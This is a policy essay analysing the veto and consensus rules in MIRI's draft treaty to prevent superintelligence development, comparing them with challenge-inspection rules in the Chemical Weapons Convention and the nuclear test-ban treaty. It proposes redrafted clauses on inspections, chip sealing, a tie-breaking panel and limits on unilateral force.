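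If Washington isn't satisfied with the explanation, it can take the matter to the Council, which can share information, ask the Technical Body for documents and hold closed technical sessions. None of these steps has a time limit. The Council can then find a violation and demand extra monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. Each of these decisions needs the consent of both members, and nothing in the draft stops an accused member from voting, so it can block any of them.

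Like the GATT Council, the treaty's Council would work by positive consensus, taking no action unless its members agreed. But it would have only two members, so the accused would face only its accuser, with no other governments to press it as they pressed the United States over the Section 337 report. Other states could join the debate only if both members agreed to invite them.

Washington could instead ask for a challenge inspection, without waiting for the explanation. Once a request is approved, the accused party must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime other parties may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. These rules would have made the clean-up at Parchin much harder. But approval also requires consensus, so the accused party could veto an inspection of itself or an ally.

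Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspection team, so an accused state that did not want to be seen using its veto could approve the inspection and then object to the inspectors. The Technical Body would keep lists of acceptable inspectors to prevent such disputes, but the draft has no rule for a party that removes every name from its list.

### Clauses in which one objection favours caution

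By contrast, the draft requires an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, to give written approval before any training run above 10^22 operations. Either can refuse or demand changes. An American inspector who always approved American runs would gain his government nothing, because the Chinese inspector could still refuse.

This arrangement suits a treaty meant to stop dangerous training, but it gives the rival a reason to manufacture dissent. A government could hold up another country's lawful medical model by refusing approval, and the draft doesn't require it to meet a deadline or give reasons. The Technical Body can create exceptions that presume approval for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either Council member can veto them.

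The same veto weakens two other cautious clauses. The Technical Body can order a pause if monitoring shows that a model is developing worrying abilities, and owners must switch off any chips whose use it cannot verify. Since each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, an accused member could apparently cancel an order to switch off its own chips. The draft also describes future chips that the Council could disable remotely, but this would also require both votes.

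The Technical Body chooses the methods of verification, so it could adopt AI verifiers without amending the treaty. The veto would then extend to them, and a member that benefited from a lenient model could veto its replacement.

One emergency power comes closer to allowing a quick response. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of forbidden research, without the members' prior agreement. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. But the power covers only general rules, not action against a suspected site. The two members must also agree on a Director-General every four years, so either could block an appointment and leave the post empty, as the United States has done with the Appellate Body's seats.

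### Force without agreement

If the Council is deadlocked, the draft lets states act alone. A state with credible evidence that another is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty may take "protective actions", including sabotage by cyber attack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. It must publish what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop, and other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

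The draft thus requires unanimity for an inspection but no agreement for an air strike. Its most dangerous response would in effect follow the any-one rule, which is prone to false alarms. The Council is supposed to review each protective action afterwards, but it needs consensus to condemn one, so a member that bombed an innocent site could veto the finding against itself.

A government that acts on its own verdict is in the position of the United States in March 2003, when the inspectors in Iraq still wanted more time. It has more evidence than Washington had, because the draft requires the Technical Body to pass all its information, unfiltered, to both powers. But it has no right to look inside the building, which would provide the most important evidence in a case like this.

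### Why the draft relies on consensus

The researchers argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China and that the Council should reflect this. They also think a small Council can act faster than a large one. Both powers will want to rely on their own intelligence services, so the draft has them verify compliance in parallel and centralises as little as possible. It sets deadlines in hours and days in the hope that states will wait for a ruling before using force, but the researchers accept that no text can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They spell out protective actions because they consider deterrence central to the treaty and because explicit conditions may help prevent abuse.

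They also defend consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules. That argument is sound for amendments, because a threshold stays in place if members disagree about raising it, but not for inspections, because disagreement keeps a suspected site closed to inspectors.

An earlier version, which MIRI published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a central agency and a larger Council with some elected members. Its Article III let a majority approve a challenge inspection, and its Article X let a majority change the yearly limit of 20 inspections per territory. The later draft cut the Council to two members, so a majority requires both to agree. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still describes a Council that acts by unanimous consensus and approves challenge inspections.

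The veto would do little harm if both governments feared superintelligence as much as the researchers do, since neither would want to cheat. The researchers expect states to sign only under those conditions, and they concede that the political will does not exist today. But a treaty meant to last decades has to survive a change of government or opinion in one country, which is when a member would most want to use its veto.

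### Voting rules in two weapons treaties

The draft names the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for its challenge inspections, but reverses the convention's voting rule. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the members of its Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The Council has 41 members, according to FDD (2024), a research institute in Washington, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Under the same article, the Council's "deliberations shall not delay the inspection process".

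The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) makes it harder for an accuser to get an inspection. Its 51-member Council must decide within 96 hours, and an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour. Here too, the two states concerned may speak but not vote.

| | MIRI's draft | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the accused vote? | Yes, if on the Council | No | No |
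| Time for the vote | No limit | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Result if the Council does not decide | No inspection | Inspection | No inspection |
| Fewest members who can stop the inspection | 1 | 31 | 20 to 22, depending on whether the two states have seats |

An accused state would therefore need 31 supporters under one treaty and about 20 under the other, but none besides itself in MIRI's Council. The test-ban treaty also changes its default once inspectors are at work. They report within 25 days of approval by that treaty's own Council, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members votes within 72 hours to end it. Inspectors who disagree may attach their differing observations to the final report, so their dissent is recorded without causing delay.

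Both treaties let the inspection process go ahead while the accused state explains itself. Under the test-ban treaty, staff begin preparing as soon as they receive a valid request. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the inspection team must reach the country within six days of the request. MIRI's draft would not make an accuser wait for the explanation either, but its Council could impose that wait.

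The evidence that these rules work is thin. Under the test-ban treaty, no single state can block an inspection, but the treaty has never come into force because 44 named states must all ratify it and some have not. No government appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the Douma attack in 2018 instead of launching missiles. Syria could hardly have gathered the 31 votes needed to stop it. Even when an inspection is easy to start, an accuser may choose force instead, perhaps because an inspection that finds nothing seems to clear the suspect.

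### How long a review is worth

Choosing a deadline means weighing the harm of waiting against the harm of acting wrongly. Suppose that when an accusation arrives there is a 30% chance that acting on it would punish an innocent party, and that doing so would cause 10 units of harm. The expected loss from acting at once is then 3. Suppose also that each week of investigation halves the chance of this mistake, and that each week of waiting costs 0.35 because a guilty party can go on training. After *t* weeks the total expected loss is

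0.35*t* + 3 × 2^(−*t*).

| Weeks of review | Loss from delay | Loss from wrongful action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 0.19 | 1.59 |
| 6 | 2.10 | 0.05 | 2.15 |
| 9 | 3.15 | 0.01 | 3.16 |

Total loss is lowest with a review of 18 days. Among whole numbers of weeks, three is best and two is almost as good. If a party could restart the three-week review whenever it ran out, its third restart would come at week nine. By then, the total loss would already be higher than if the other parties had acted on the first day. The six extra weeks would have added 2.1 to the loss from delay and reduced the loss from wrongful action by less than 0.4.

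The best length for a review depends on how dangerous delay is. In weeks, it is log₂(3 ln 2 / c), where c is the expected loss from each week of delay, so each doubling of c shortens the best review by a week. The best review lasts 11 days when c is 0.7 and four days when c is 1.4. In the second case, the four-day review lowers the total expected loss only from 3 to 2.8, and a three-week review would raise it to nearly 4.6. If c is more than about 2.1, any review increases the expected loss.

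The figures are invented, and the assumption that harm grows in a straight line with delay is the weakest of them. With a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, much of the harm may come when the run finishes, around the twelfth day. A review ending on day 11 would then be far better than one ending on day 13, but the accuser seldom knows when the run began. The 30% chance of error is no more reliable. The American agencies that misjudged Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002 would presumably have put their own chance of error much too low.

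In the model, waiting helps only while investigators are learning something, whatever numbers are used. If the accused keeps them out, the chance of a mistake stays the same and delay adds to the loss from the first day, so a longer deadline only makes things worse.

Different responses also deserve different deadlines. If a response would do a tenth as much harm to an innocent party (0.3 instead of 3), and the harm from delay stays at 0.35 a week, the best choice is to act immediately. If it would do ten times as much harm (30 instead of 3), the best review lasts about 41 days. A treaty could therefore require suspicious chips to be switched off at once and allow several weeks of review before any response that cannot be undone. Switching off the chips also reduces the harm from delay. If that harm fell from 0.35 to 0.05 a week, the best review before a moderately harmful penalty would grow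 from 18 days to about 38.

### Inspection without a vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule cannot simply replace the one in MIRI's draft, because a Council of two has no voters left if the United States accuses China and neither may vote. Every disagreement between two members is one against one, so the default rule decides it. The redraft below therefore makes inspection a right and relies on the draft's yearly limit to discourage frivolous requests.

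> A party may request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The inspected party shall admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the two parties do not agree on a team within 12 hours, the Technical Body shall draw one by lot from the lists the two parties approved before the request. Ten of the 20 yearly inspections in a Council member's territory are reserved for the other Council member.

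The last sentence prevents an abuse that the new right would make possible. The draft counts all inspections in a territory towards the limit of 20, whoever requests them. If the Council could no longer refuse requests, an ally of the accused could use up the whole allowance by demanding 20 pointless inspections in January.

The main drawback is the loss of secrecy. Each Council member would have to open up to 20 sites a year, including military ones, to inspectors it had approved only in general. The draft already allows more automated monitoring and less foreign access at sensitive sites. A challenge inspection could follow similar limits, but each limit would also make it easier for a guilty party to hide violations. A request would also reveal what the accuser's intelligence services know. To discourage harassment, the treaty could borrow the test-ban treaty's penalties for abusive requests,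 which include paying the costs and temporarily losing the right to request inspections. These penalties should apply only to requests found to be abusive, since penalizing every inspection that found nothing would deter honest accusers.

### A pause that ends by itself

The next clause covers what happens while the parties argue about the evidence.

> If the inspectors find undeclared chips, or if any inspector cannot establish what the chips have been used for, the inspected party shall switch them off and the inspectors shall seal them. If the party does not admit the inspectors in time, it shall stop all training above 10^22 operations and receive no new chips until it admits them. The seals come off after 21 days unless the panel has found a violation.

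One inspector's doubt is enough to stop the chips, so a planted inspector cannot protect them by calling everything compliant. This is the any-one rule again, and it will produce false alarms, but here the response is easy to reverse. At the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, sealing 1,000 chips for three weeks costs about $1 million, and sealing 100,000 costs about $100 million. An owner who was serving customers would lose more than the rent. An accuser could also plant an inspector who is never satisfied. If all ten of a rival's reserved inspections led to a full pause, the affected sites would lose a total of 210 days of work a year.

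The pause ends automatically, which protects the accused from an accuser who prefers the pause to a verdict. Under snapback the default permanently favoured the accuser, whereas here each side has something to lose if nobody decides. If the deadline passes without a finding, a guilty party gets its chips back, but at a site that the others now know about and that the treaty requires it to declare.

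The clause is weakest against a party that keeps inspectors out. Inspectors cannot seal chips in a building they cannot enter, so a hidden run on 1,000 chips could still finish on the twelfth day. The other parties can stop visible work by halting approved training runs and chip transfers. Both measures are easy to check and easy to lift, because under the draft foreign inspectors already attend every approved run and the Technical Body must approve every transfer. However, they would hurt a state with a large lawful AI industry much more than one that had put all its effort into the hidden site, and they would also hurt an innocent government protecting an unrelated secret.

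### A date and a third vote

> A panel of three shall decide by majority whether a violation took place, within 21 days of the inspection's scheduled start date, or within seven if the inspected party has refused access. Each Council member shall name one panellist. The third shall be the next available person on a list of nine people, ordered by lot, that the Council agreed on when the treaty came into force. If a member names nobody within two days, the next person on the list takes that seat. People stay on the list until the Council agrees on their replacements.

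The panel has 21 days for the whole inquiry, so nobody gains time by raising objections one after another. The period starts on the date the inspection was due, even if it took place later. If the party refuses access, the deadline is seven days, because the panel is unlikely to learn much more and may treat the refusal as evidence. If the party opens the site within those seven days, the panel has the rest of the 21.

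The list keeps a state from stopping the panel by refusing to name anyone to it, as some states did with commissioners in 1950. A government that blocked every new candidate would only keep the existing people on the list. However, those people may grow old, lose their expertise or come under pressure, and the member states might never agree on successors.

The larger problem is political, because one person from a third country would hold the casting vote whenever the American and Chinese panellists disagreed. That would probably happen every time either government was accused. Both governments would have reason to bribe or threaten that person, and to oppose the clause itself. The Soviet Union rejected a neutral administrator, which was a much smaller concession. Without a third vote, however, the negotiators can only choose which of the two powers wins every deadlock.

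Deciding too quickly is also a risk. On the model's assumptions, three weeks of investigation would cut the chance that a finding punishes an innocent party from 30% to just under 4%. A panel that works up to its deadline may also rush the last steps, as FDA reviewers seem to have done. It should therefore answer any dissent in writing and order only measures it can undo, such as extra monitoring or moving chips to storage. The draft lets the Council demand that a party give up hardware, and a good rule would forbid anyone to destroy that hardware until the case can no longer be reopened.

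### One reopening

> Each side may ask the panel once to reopen a finding, on evidence it could not have presented before. The panel shall decide within seven days, and the finding stays in force meanwhile. Other parties may give their evidence to either side but may not ask to reopen the finding themselves.

Both sides have this right because a finding of compliance can also be wrong. The finding stays in force during the seven days, so a losing party has no reason to ask just to cause delay. The restriction on other parties prevents an ally from reopening the argument on the accused's behalf.

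Some true evidence would arrive too late. The autopsy results from Sverdlovsk appeared 13 years after the Soviet denial, and a party that had used its one request to reopen the finding in the first month could not have presented them. A fixed yearly review of every finding still in force would help, since a party could not make it happen earlier or more often. Parties may also hold evidence back to use in the reopening, and the panel would have to judge whether they could have produced it earlier. That judgment is a matter of opinion, and the third panellist would again have the deciding vote.

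For the hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, with training that began on the day of the accusation, the two versions compare as follows.

| Day | MIRI's draft, accused uses its veto | Redraft, access granted | Redraft, access refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No inspection | Inspectors enter and seal the chips | Approved training and chip deliveries stop |
| 5 | Explanation due | Chips still off | Measures continue |
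| 8 | No deadline | Chips still off | Panel decides |
| 12 | Hidden run could finish | Chips still off | Hidden run could finish |
| 22 | No deadline | Panel decides | Any reopening of the finding is over if requested at once |
| 29 | No deadline | Any reopening is over if requested at once | Measures continue until the site opens |

### Limits on the use of force

The draft could also forbid protective actions against a site while inspectors have access to it or its chips are under seal. A government that fears a hidden training run could then seek inspection before bombing the site, and the accused would have a strong reason to admit inspectors. The accuser would lose the advantage of surprise and would have to trust the seals, although the researchers judge that the security features in today's chips are too weak for remote monitoring and want inspectors on site.

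The ban on force should lapse if the accused refuses access, so the most dangerous case would be handled much as it is in MIRI's draft. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could reach the banned threshold of 10^24 operations in little more than a day, before any inspector arrived. To leave a margin, though, the researchers set that threshold below the level they consider dangerous, and many existing models took more operations to train. A government that learned of such a run would usually have some time before it had to choose between accepting the result and attacking.
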